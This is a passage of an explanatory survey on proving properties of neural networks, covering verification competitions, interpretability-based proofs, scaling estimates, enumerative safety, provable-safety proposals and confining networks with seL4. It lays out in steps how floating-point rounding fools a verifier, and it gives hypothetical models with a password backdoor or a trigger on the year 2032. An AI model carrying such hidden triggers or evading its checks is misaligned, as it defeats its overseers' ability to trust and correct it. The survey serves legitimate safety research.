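| Classifying sentences | 4,000 | 20 s | 418 | 662 | 0 |
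| Images, vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 100 s | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 480 s | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Images, CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 100 s | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Images, VGG16 | 138 million | 20 min on average | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The largest network, VGG16, was by far the easiest of the image classifiers to verify, so the number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. Each VGG16 question concerns one photograph and allows changes to between one pixel and all 150,528. If the permitted changes are small enough, most units stay on the same side of zero, and the tool has few units to split into cases. A vision transformer with a two-thousandth as many parameters is harder partly because it multiplies quantities that all depend on the image. The transformers in that test had already been made shallower and narrower than usual.

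These percentages also depend on the choice of questions. The vision transformer questions exclude images that a basic method could verify and images for which an attack had found a counterexample. The 62% that α,β-CROWN proved is therefore not the share of ordinary images for which such a proof is possible.

A separate test by Konstantin Kaulen, one of the organisers, gives a better idea of that share. He ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 ordinary test images for each of six networks trained to be robust, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. One network, trained to withstand changes of up to 2 brightness steps out of 255 in every pixel, classified 84% of the images correctly, and the tool proved that 66% were both correct and robust. For a network of the same design trained to withstand changes of 8 steps, accuracy fell to 57% and the share proved both correct and robust fell to 35%.

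Some groups of properties are not about images. One concerns whether a controller keeps a simulated machine safe when starting from any state in a given range, and another whether a network that plans electricity generation stays within the power grid's limits. Many of the properties are false. In a smaller second track, α,β-CROWN and three other tools refuted all 50 properties in a group about monotonicity in the ACAS Xu networks. A monotonicity property requires an output to move in only one direction as an input increases.

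A proof about a language system may cover only a small part of it, as with the sentence classifier. A language model turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and a network with about 4,000 parameters then sorts these into two classes. The tools verify only the small network. The region for each sentence is the smallest box containing the numbers for a set of automatically generated variations, so another paraphrase could fall outside it.

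No group in the main track contains a GPT-type large language model. Ladner and colleagues cite a 2026 preprint on ZonoGPT, whose title describes it as a step "towards" verifying large GPT models.

Most of these tools need no proof script, so once people have written the property, the rest is computing time. The time limits for the whole main track add up to 132 hours. People put their effort into building the tools, and language models have begun to help with that too. The runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 3,108 questions. Two people built it in two months with Claude Code, mostly using Claude Opus 4.8.

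The competition has grown quickly. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports 8 teams and 16 groups in the main track, compared with 13 tools and 24 groups a year later.

### Whether to believe the tools

A proof assistant relies on a small checker, but users of these tools generally have to trust the whole program. Eight of the 13 tools received penalties for wrong answers or missing counterexamples in 2026. One tool received 955 penalties because of a last-minute bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, received 94. α,β-CROWN received one, in a group of problems whose designers had hidden counterexamples in the networks to catch false claims of proof.

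Such mistakes are harder to detect when nobody knows the right answer. A tool called ACT reported proving all 200 vision-transformer properties, 77 more than the winner. No other tool confirmed the extra proofs, and Ladner and colleagues warn that false proofs may go undetected in this group because its designers had removed the images with known counterexamples. ACT also received ten penalties in other groups.

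The organisers hope to eventually require every tool to produce a proof that a separate program can check. This program would play the same role as the one that checks CompCert's register allocation.

### Proofs that use an explanation of the network

Competition tools use a network's structure and weights, but no explanation of why it gives the right answers. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried to shorten proofs by starting with mechanistic interpretability, which means studying a trained network to find the methods it uses.

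The researchers trained 151 small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, to return the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each had one layer and about 8,300 parameters. On average, they gave the right answer for 99.92% of the 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs.

The transformers use attention, a mechanism that gives each of the four numbers a share of influence over the answer. Gross and colleagues found that raising a number by 1 multiplies its influence by about 3.4. In the list 5, 13, 10, 2, the number 13 therefore gets about 40 times as much influence as 10. The network then copies the numbers to its output in proportion to their influence, so its answer is 13. Lists with numbers close together are harder because the largest number gets a smaller share. In the list 12, 13, 12, 12, the number 13 gets only about 53% of the influence.

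Each proof has two parts. One is a procedure that calculates a minimum accuracy from the network's weights. The other is a theorem that, for any weights, this minimum is never above the true accuracy. Gross and colleagues measured the length of a proof by the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation. They compared 102 strategies, including these:

| Strategy | Operations | Accuracy proved, on average |
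|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Check lists with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Bound parts of the network separately | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| The same, without the correction described below | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

The first strategy needs no explanation of the network, but each extra number in the list would multiply the number of inputs by 64. Gross and colleagues could feasibly try every input only for lists of up to four numbers.

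The second strategy needs about 4 million times fewer operations. It relies on a theorem about transformers of this design. For example, the list 5, 13, 9, 2 has 13 as its largest number and 2 as its last. The network is right on this list if it is right on all the lists that keep the same maximum and last number and contain at most one other number from the original, such as 5, 13, 5, 2 and 9, 13, 9, 2. This is because attention averages the effects of the numbers, and an average can't be worse than the worst effect in it. The calculation also assumes the least favourable order of the numbers. It counts some lists as failures even though the network gets them right, which lowers the bound to 95.3%.

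The third strategy saves another factor of 16 by assuming the worst for each part of the network separately. It loses accuracy for the same reason as the interval method. Suppose *y* can be anything from 0 to 10, one part of the network contributes *y*, and another contributes −*y* plus an amount between −1 and 1. The total is never below −1. But minimising the parts separately gives 0 for the first (at *y* = 0) and −11 for the second (at *y* = 10), so the proved lower bound is −11.

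Gross and colleagues correct for this by moving the average effect of *y* from the second part into the first. The first part becomes *y* − *y* = 0, the second keeps only the small amount, and the proved minimum is −1, which is exact. The correction works because they know the second part depends mostly on *y*. It raises the accuracy they can prove from 34.9% to 70.2% with about the same number of operations.

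Better explanations also gave better bounds. Some strategies replace the table of attention scores with a simpler one in which only the size of each number matters. When a network's real table was closer to this simple form, a proof of the same length could establish higher accuracy, although the relation was loose.

### Small errors that add up

The simplified attention table is very close to the real one, which the network calculates by multiplying several smaller tables together. To shorten the proof further, Gross and colleagues simplified each smaller table before multiplying. Each simplification introduced a small error, and they had to assume that the errors combined in the worst possible way. The resulting upper bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the proof no longer established any useful accuracy.

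If a hundred errors are each +0.01 or −0.01 at random, they mostly cancel, and their total is typically about 0.1 in magnitude. In the worst case they all have the same sign, and the magnitude is 1. A proof has to allow for that worst case unless it shows that the errors must partly cancel.

Gross and colleagues suspect that many networks have no short explanation for why the errors cancel. They suggest replacing the worst case with an estimate of the typical case. That might give useful figures for larger networks, but the result would no longer be a proof.

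### Modular addition and group operations

Most transformers have a layer of units with a function such as ReLU between the attention layers, but the transformers that find the largest number do not. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studies this kind of layer in networks that add numbers as on a clock (on a twelve-hour dial, 9 + 7 = 4). Calculating such a layer's output for every possible input is the slowest part of a proof about a small transformer.

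Yip and colleagues found that the layer approximates the area under a curve. Each unit contributes one rectangle, as in a standard estimate of an integral, and a known trigonometric formula gives the total area. They used this to look for a useful bound that can be computed in a number of steps proportional to the number of parameters. For any method that reads every parameter, the number of steps must grow at least that fast.

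A group operation is a rule for combining two elements of a set, such as clock addition or performing one rotation after another. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) compares two explanations of networks that learned such operations. For one network, a proof based on the first explanation guaranteed 100% accuracy, but a proof based on the second could guarantee no more than 0%, so the second explanation didn't help prove the network right. The first explanation gave useful bounds on accuracy for most of the trained networks, but not all.

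*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats proofs about a neural network mainly as a way to test explanations of how it works, since a vague or mistaken explanation won't support a short proof with a tight bound.

*Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) proves that idealised networks for clock addition almost surely become perfectly accurate as the number of units grows without limit. The theorem covers networks that the researchers constructed from regular waves, not the trained weights. The theorem resembles a proof about seL4's abstract specification without the proof that connects that specification to the C code.

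### Real numbers, floating-point numbers and other assumptions

Most verification methods treat a network as a calculation with real numbers, but computers use floating-point numbers, which have limited digits, and round after each operation. In the common 32-bit format, 16,777,216 + 1 gives 16,777,216, because the format cannot represent 16,777,217. Subtracting 16,777,216 then gives 0, but doing the subtraction before adding 1 gives 1. Programs that add the same numbers in different orders can therefore produce different outputs from the same network.

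Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used this to find counterexamples to properties that a verifier claimed to have proved. Their method has three steps:

1. They darken a photograph until the verifier only just accepts that the network is robust around it. Making it darker by a further ten-millionth would change the verdict.
2. They use the verifier to find the permitted change that brings the network closest to a different answer.
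3. They make tiny random changes to this altered image, staying within the permitted region, until rounding errors push the network over the edge.

The verifier, MIPVerify, had reported that no such image existed. Jia and Rinard repeated the search with the same network run in five ways on CPUs and GPUs, because each way produces different rounding errors. They also showed that an attacker who can choose the network's weights can fool CROWN, a forerunner of the tool that won in 2026.

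These images lie extremely close to the boundary between two answers. An ordinary photograph is unlikely to land there by chance, so the gap matters more when someone is trying to break the system. A safety margin closes the gap only if someone proves it is larger than any possible rounding error. Reluplex used floating-point numbers for speed, and Katz and colleagues admit that their precautions against rounding errors don't guarantee correct results.

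Jia and Rinard recommend that verifiers account for rounding in both the network and their own calculations, for example by always rounding lower limits down and upper limits up. Another solution is to use networks that calculate with whole numbers. The competition tool PyRAT accounts for floating-point errors when it runs on an ordinary processor. Formal proofs can also cover floating-point arithmetic, as CompCert's has since 2012.

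Until recently, the competition's organisers accepted counterexamples that broke the stated limits by a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property, another could give a counterexample to it, and both could count as correct. In 2026, a counterexample could overturn another tool's proof only if it met the limits with no tolerance when the organisers ran the network with one fixed version of the software. This makes the verdict repeatable, but a different version could still give a different output.

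The proofs also assume that the verified file is the network that runs in practice. For the competition, designers replaced a group of database networks with a single larger one, and most of an object detector with a much smaller network. Results for these replacements don't carry over to the originals. A collision-avoidance proof also assumes that the sensors report the right distances and speeds, and that the processor and the software running the network work correctly.

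## From lines of code to billions of parameters

The seL4 team spent about 11 person-years on the specifications and proofs for a kernel with 8,700 lines of C. If effort and proof length grew in proportion to code size, verifying a billion-line program would take about 1.3 million person-years and 23 billion lines of proof. The same estimate applies to a network with a billion parameters if each parameter counts as a line.

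### The arithmetic and its variants

Other figures from the two projects, and from the xv6 kernel that Kaashoek and Zeldovich verified with AI agents, give different results:

| Basis | Person-years spent | Lines of program | Person-years per billion lines | Lines of proof per billion lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4, all work including discarded attempts | 25 | 7,500 (verified) | 3.3 million | 27 billion |
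| seL4, specifications and proofs only | 11 | 8,700 | 1.3 million | 23 billion |
| seL4, forecast for proving a second kernel | 6 | 8,700 | 690,000 | no forecast |
| CompCert in 2009 | 3 | 5,900 | 510,000 | 5.4 billion |
| xv6, with agents writing the proofs | 0.6 | 6,657 | 90,000 | 240 billion |

CompCert's effort per line of compiler code changed little as the compiler grew. Leroy (2011) reported in *Verifying a compiler* that the project had taken 50,000 lines of Rocq and 4 person-years. If compiler code still made up 14% of those lines, a billion lines of compiler code would take about 570,000 person-years at the same rate.

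Machine-written proofs would cut the labour to a fourteenth of the 1.3 million person-years estimated from seL4, but the proof would be ten times as long. The xv6 project produced nearly 16,000 lines a day, and at that rate 240 billion lines would take about 41,000 years. Many groups of agents could work in parallel, though people would then have to divide the work and specify how the parts fit together. Labour per line would have to fall to a ninetieth of what xv6 needed to bring the total down to 1,000 person-years. The estimates of labour, proof length and time would each be a thousand times larger for a network with a trillion parameters.

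All these figures assume that effort grows in proportion to size. A billion lines is 115,000 times the size of seL4, so if effort grew with the square of size, as proof length roughly does for individual lemmas, seL4's 11 person-years would become 145 billion. No verified program is close enough to a billion lines to show which assumption is better.

### One proof can cover many parameters

Programmers write each line of a kernel to do a particular job. Parameters are data, and a short program uses them all in the same way. This C code calculates the weighted sums for one layer:

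```c
for (i = 0; i < m; i++) {
  y[i] = 0;
  for (j = 0; j < n; j++)
    y[i] += w[i][j] * x[j];
}
```

If `m` and `n` are both 4,096, the loop uses 16.8 million parameters. Doubling both numbers raises this to 67 million without changing the code. A proof that the loop calculates weighted sums can cover every size and every choice of weights. CompCert's theorem similarly holds for every source program, so compiling a million-line program requires no new proof about the compiler.

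The whole program that runs a trained network repeats a few operations of this kind. If it had 10,000 lines, verifying it at seL4's rate would take about 13 person-years, whether the network had a thousand parameters or a billion. Fast code for graphics processors would probably take more work, because it runs many calculations at once. The proof would show that the computer runs the network correctly, but the network's answers could still be wrong.

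A single theorem can also bound what a network does. If every input to a unit lies between −1 and 1, the weighted sum of the inputs lies between −*B* and *B*, where *B* is the sum of the weights' absolute values. The proof takes a line or two and works for any number of weights, so a new network only requires calculating *B*.

Automatic tools for neural networks rely on theorems like this, so seL4's rate is a very poor predictor of the effort they require. Applying that rate to VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, gives 174,000 person-years. The winning tool in the 2026 competition proved all 18 properties of that network, with an average time limit of 20 minutes each, though these properties were far narrower than functional correctness.

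### Why a network could be harder than a program

The bound *B* can be very loose. With 4,096 weights of size 0.01, *B* is about 41. If each input is 1 or −1 at random, the sum typically has a magnitude of about 0.64, which is 64 times smaller. This ratio grows with the square root of the number of weights. Proving a tighter bound requires ruling out inputs whose signs all match those of the weights, and the inputs depend on every earlier layer.

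The seL4 team designed the kernel to avoid dependencies between distant parts of the code, for example by excluding most concurrency. Ordinary training adjusts a neural network's parameters to improve its results, even if the changes make distant parts of the network depend on each other.

Some of what a network learns may also have no short description. A rule for adding numbers covers infinitely many sums, but if a network has memorised a million unrelated telephone numbers, a complete specification of its answers would have to include the whole list. Nobody knows how much of what a large language model has learned would have to be listed this way.

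Language models also have a more basic problem, which is the lack of a specification. The seL4 team wrote 4,900 lines that define what every kernel call should do. Nobody has an equivalent for a general-purpose language model, so there is no functional-correctness theorem for which to estimate the proof effort.

The arithmetic can therefore give a rough estimate of the effort needed to prove the correctness of ordinary software around a network, such as the program that runs it. It also shows that people could not verify a billion lines of kernel code with the methods of 2009. It gives no upper or lower limit on the effort needed to certify the network itself, since some properties take only minutes of computing to prove and others have no known proof method.

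### Enumerative safety

Researchers who can't specify everything a network should do may still hope to rule out particular bad behaviours. Olah (2023), in *Interpretability Dreams*, gives "a model will never lie" as an example of the claims he would like to make. Testing can't establish such a claim, because the claim also covers inputs that nobody has tried.

In 2022, Olah and his colleagues at the AI company Anthropic suggested that if researchers had a complete list of a network's features, they could examine that list instead of every possible input. A feature is something the network represents internally, such as "this text is in German". *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) calls this hope enumerative safety. The aim is a complete, understandable list that guarantees the network won't do anything dangerous, such as deceive people.

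The main obstacle is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units. For example, two units can represent three features if the features' directions in a plane are 120 degrees apart. Projecting the units' values onto a feature's direction gives a reading for that feature. If only feature A is present, at strength 1, the readings are 1 for A and −0.5 for each of the others. ReLU turns the negative readings into 0, so the result is exact. If A and B are both present at strength 1, each reads 0.5 instead of 1. The scheme therefore works well when features rarely occur together. Neither unit corresponds to a single feature, however, so listing the units doesn't identify the features.

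A sparse autoencoder is a second network meant to recover the features. It is trained to rebuild the first network's internal values from a long list of directions, using only a few at a time. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* reports that the resulting features were easier to interpret than those from comparable methods. Training the autoencoder took orders of magnitude less computation than training the original model.

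Even a complete list of a model's features would not amount to a functional-correctness proof. A useful model probably needs some concept of deception to understand a novel or recognise a fraud, so finding a deception feature doesn't prove that the model deceives anyone. The Anthropic researchers suggested more precise claims, such as that no deception feature takes part in certain circuits (groups of connected features). Proving such a claim requires knowing both the features and how they connect, and it still wouldn't show that the model's answers are right.

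Completeness is much easier to check in a kernel than in a neural network. All of seL4's operations are in its source code, and Isabelle rejects a proof that leaves one out. Researchers have no such check for a list of a network's features, and a person or another model has to decide what each feature means.

Olah describes the idea as vague and highly speculative, with a significant chance of not working. He hopes that features form families, which would make a very long list manageable. An earlier study found units that respond to a particular word in a particular language. If such a family covered 1,000 words in 50 languages, a list of the words and a list of the languages would describe all 50,000 features. AI systems could also interpret the features, but Olah points out that people would then have to trust the AI doing the audit.

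Critics doubt that a complete list of features would describe everything a network does. *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* questions the assumption that all of a network's computation breaks down into interpretable features. Bushnaq argues in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that the features a model computes with need not form the kind of dictionary for its internal values that sparse autoencoders are designed to find.

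Bushnaq also warns that an explanation of a network can have large gaps even when the error in its output is small. He suggests that if someone destroyed 95% of GPT-4's circuits, the remaining 5% might still predict most common words roughly correctly. An incomplete list of features could therefore look nearly complete in a test of average performance, yet omit features responsible for the rare behaviour that a safety guarantee has to rule out.

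More recent work has not removed these doubts. *Open problems in mechanistic interpretability*, a 2025 survey, concludes that current methods for breaking networks into parts lack solid theoretical foundations. *Position*, a 2026 conference paper by Peng, Movva and colleagues, acknowledges a series of negative results for sparse autoencoders but defends their use for discovering concepts that nobody knew to look for. This aim is more modest than enumerative safety, because a method that finds 999 of 1,000 features would be excellent for discovery, but the missing feature could invalidate a guarantee.

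### The case for provable guarantees

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) argues that mathematical proof is the only way to guarantee safe artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities. People would define formal limits on what actions may occur, and the AI system would have to supply a proof that each action it recommends is safe, so no one would need to understand the whole network.

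They expected progress in automated theorem proving and mechanistic interpretability to make this work increasingly routine. Theorem proving has developed much as they hoped, as the xv6 proof shows. Interpretability is much further behind. Gross and colleagues used explanations of how transformers work to prove facts about them, but those transformers had only about 8,300 parameters.

In a talk titled *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes another approach, in which an automatic method extracts Python code from a network that has learned to add numbers. The researchers then translate the code into the verification language Dafny and prove that it adds any numbers correctly, including ones not in the training set. Tegmark calls this a toy example. The proof is about the extracted code, so it covers the network only if someone also proves that the two always agree. For addition, one could run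 the verified code instead of the network, but no such replacement is known for a large language model.

Tegmark also argues that AGI without quantitative safety bounds should be illegal, and compares it to selling drugs without them. *Provably Safe AI* doesn't describe how to calculate such bounds for a large model.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) sets out a more general framework with three components. A world model describes how the AI system can affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces the safety guarantee. The guarantee can be an upper limit on the probability of harm instead of a proof that harm is impossible. The world model can be incomplete, but it should include every effect relevant to the specification and, where feasible, err on the side of caution.

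For example, a world model for a delivery drone can allow any wind up to 20 metres per second instead of predicting the wind. The verifier can then look for a flight plan that is safe in any such wind, but the guarantee would not cover a wind of 25 metres per second.

### Objections about the real world

Dickson (2024) objects in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like complete symbolic rules. He argues that even with such rules, it would be very hard to get accurate enough data about the starting conditions to derive strong guarantees. He finds it puzzling that leading advocates of formal verification have mostly dismissed limits that engineers have known about for decades.

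A probabilistic guarantee doesn't avoid this problem. Suppose a proof limits the chance of an accident to one in a million if the world model is correct, but there is a 1% chance that the model omits something important. The overall chance of an accident could then be as high as about 1%, and tightening the proof's limit to one in ten million would barely change that.

A cautious model succeeds in the seL4 proof because the processor limits which memory user programs can access. The proof can therefore allow those programs to do anything to the memory they can access. It can't rule out leaks through caches, because its model leaves caches out. The world model for an AI that advises hospitals would have to leave out far more, and nothing like a processor's memory protection limits what doctors and patients do with the AI's advice.

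Supporters of provable guarantees reply that the slow adoption of formal methods is only weak evidence about their future. They expect more powerful adversaries to make proofs more necessary, and AI that is better at mathematics to make proofs easier to write. The second prediction has held up well so far. But better theorem provers don't supply the missing facts about the world, so they don't resolve Dickson's main objection.

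Other critics object more to particular claims than to formal verification itself. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) says he likes the method and values a mix of approaches, but that many papers substantially over-claim.

### Estimates instead of proofs

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety research organisation, wants guarantees based on a network's internal workings but considers proof too strict a standard. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* calls provable guarantees for large networks "unworkable as a long-term goal". A proof has to account for every way parts of a network might interact, including interactions irrelevant to the behaviour in question.

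ARC also points out that it is hard to prove that something has no structure. Mathematicians believe that each digit makes up a tenth of the decimal expansion of π, but nobody has proved it. They usually argue for it by treating the digits as random, because nobody has found a pattern. ARC calls this kind of argument a heuristic explanation. The default assumption is that there is no further structure, and the conclusion may change if somebody finds some.

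To measure how much an explanation explains, ARC adds up its "surprise" in bits, where one bit is the surprise of a coin landing heads. Its example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight true-or-false inputs. The circuit outputs TRUE for all 256 possible inputs, and ARC compares four accounts of why:

- With no explanation, each of the 256 outputs could have been TRUE or FALSE, so the total is 256 bits.
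- The last gate is an OR gate, which outputs TRUE for three quarters of random inputs. Noticing this costs 1 bit and leaves 256 × log₂(4/3), or about 106 bits, for a total of about 107.
- The NOT gates in the circuit's two halves also follow a pattern, which makes the two inputs to the last gate slightly more likely to differ. Noticing this too raises the cost to 16 bits and leaves about 91, so the total falls by only a fraction of a bit.
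- The AND and OR gates follow a pattern as well. Together, the patterns mean that one half of the circuit always gives the opposite result to the other, so the OR of the two is always TRUE. Noticing all this costs 23 bits and leaves nothing unexplained.

The last explanation is also a proof, but ARC doesn't require explanations to be proofs, or to be short. For the memorised telephone numbers, the list itself would be good enough if no other explanation had a lower total.

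ARC tested the approach on the transformer that Gross and colleagues trained to find the largest of several numbers. ARC estimated the errors instead of assuming the worst case for each, and got much closer to the network's true accuracy than the proofs did.

Unlike a valid proof, a heuristic estimate can be wrong. Suppose a network behaves well unless its input contains a secret password. No valid proof can show that this network behaves well on all inputs, but a heuristic explanation could miss the password and predict good behaviour anyway. To address this, ARC proposes searching thoroughly for structure, and it expects to build the explanation during training so that the explanation can account for such backdoors.

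A main use of these estimates is to measure the risk of rare failures. If a model fails on one input in a billion, a million random tests have only about a 0.1% chance of finding a failure. The failure could still become common after deployment, when the inputs change. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Hilton's team has tested methods for estimating such probabilities from a model's internals, but only on transformers with one to four layers.

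In 2026, Paul Christiano returned to lead ARC. In *Returning to ARC*, he describes its plan as two bets. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which he considers very likely even for models with trillions of parameters. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon, which he gives a less than even chance. If both bets hold, computers could search for explanations much as they now train networks, and the effort would be measured in computing power rather than person-years per parameter.

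Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. One is to extend its methods to models trained on real-world data. This is harder than explaining a network that finds the largest number, because a language model's success also depends on facts about the world. Analyzing arithmetic alone can't explain why "Paris" is a good continuation of "the capital of France is". Christiano says a main argument against working on ARC's project is that developers could still push existing safety methods much harder.

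### Proving a checker of the network's outputs

CompCert's register allocation suggests a cheaper target. An unverified program proposes an answer, and a small verified checker accepts or rejects it. Leroy showed that this gives as strong a guarantee as proving the program that proposes the answers. For a network, the theorem would be

Check(*q*, *a*) = true ⇒ *a* is a correct answer to question *q*.

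The network doesn't appear in this statement, so neither its size nor its training affects the proof. For example, a network might propose an exam timetable, and a checker might confirm that no student has two exams at once and no room is over capacity. If the checker were 100 lines long, proving it correct at seL4's rate would take about six or seven weeks.

When an answer is hard to check unaided, the program that produces it can also produce a proof that it is acceptable, so the user needs to trust only the proof checker. Leroy describes this approach, called proof-carrying code, for compilers. Tegmark and Omohundro want AI systems to provide such proofs for the actions they recommend, and language models that write Isabelle proofs already work this way.

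A checker doesn't guarantee that the network will ever give an acceptable answer, just as CompCert's theorem would still hold if the compiler rejected every program. A person can step in when the checker rejects every timetable, but an aircraft in flight needs a safe backup immediately, and somebody has to verify the backup too. The checker also can't enforce conditions that nobody wrote down, such as leaving students enough time to walk between buildings. Nobody can write a complete checker for essays or medical advice.

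### Proving the software that confines the network

seL4 suggests confining the network instead of checking each answer. The kernel's theorems hold for any user program, so they would hold for a program that runs a network of any size. An operator could let the network read a camera and send messages to one other program, and give it no capability to anything else. The kernel proof already exists, so the remaining work would be to set up the permissions and verify any trusted programs around the network.

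Confinement doesn't make the permitted messages safe. A network that can only send text to a person can still give dangerous advice. If the network controls a machine through a permitted channel, it can send a harmful command, so that channel also needs a checker.

The hardware creates another gap. Large neural networks usually run on graphics processors, which can read and write memory directly. As with any such device under seL4, an operator would have to trust either the driver or unproved code that restricts the device. The largest models also run on many connected machines, and a proof about one kernel doesn't cover the connections between them. The existing proofs apply much more directly to a small neural network on a single ordinary processor.

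### Proving one narrow property of the network

A proof can also be about the network itself. For example, Katz and colleagues proved that the collision-avoidance networks never advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead. A property like this can address a specific hazard.

The proof doesn't cover any other situation, and the property may be too weak, because advice other than "clear of conflict" could still send the aircraft the wrong way. The result also depends on the verification tool being correct, and rounding errors could invalidate it unless the proof accounts for them.

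Proving the same property for more inputs adds computing time rather than person-years. Testing VGG16 on 10,000 photographs at 20 minutes each would take one machine about 139 days. Even if every test ended in a proof, the proofs would cover only small changes to those photographs.
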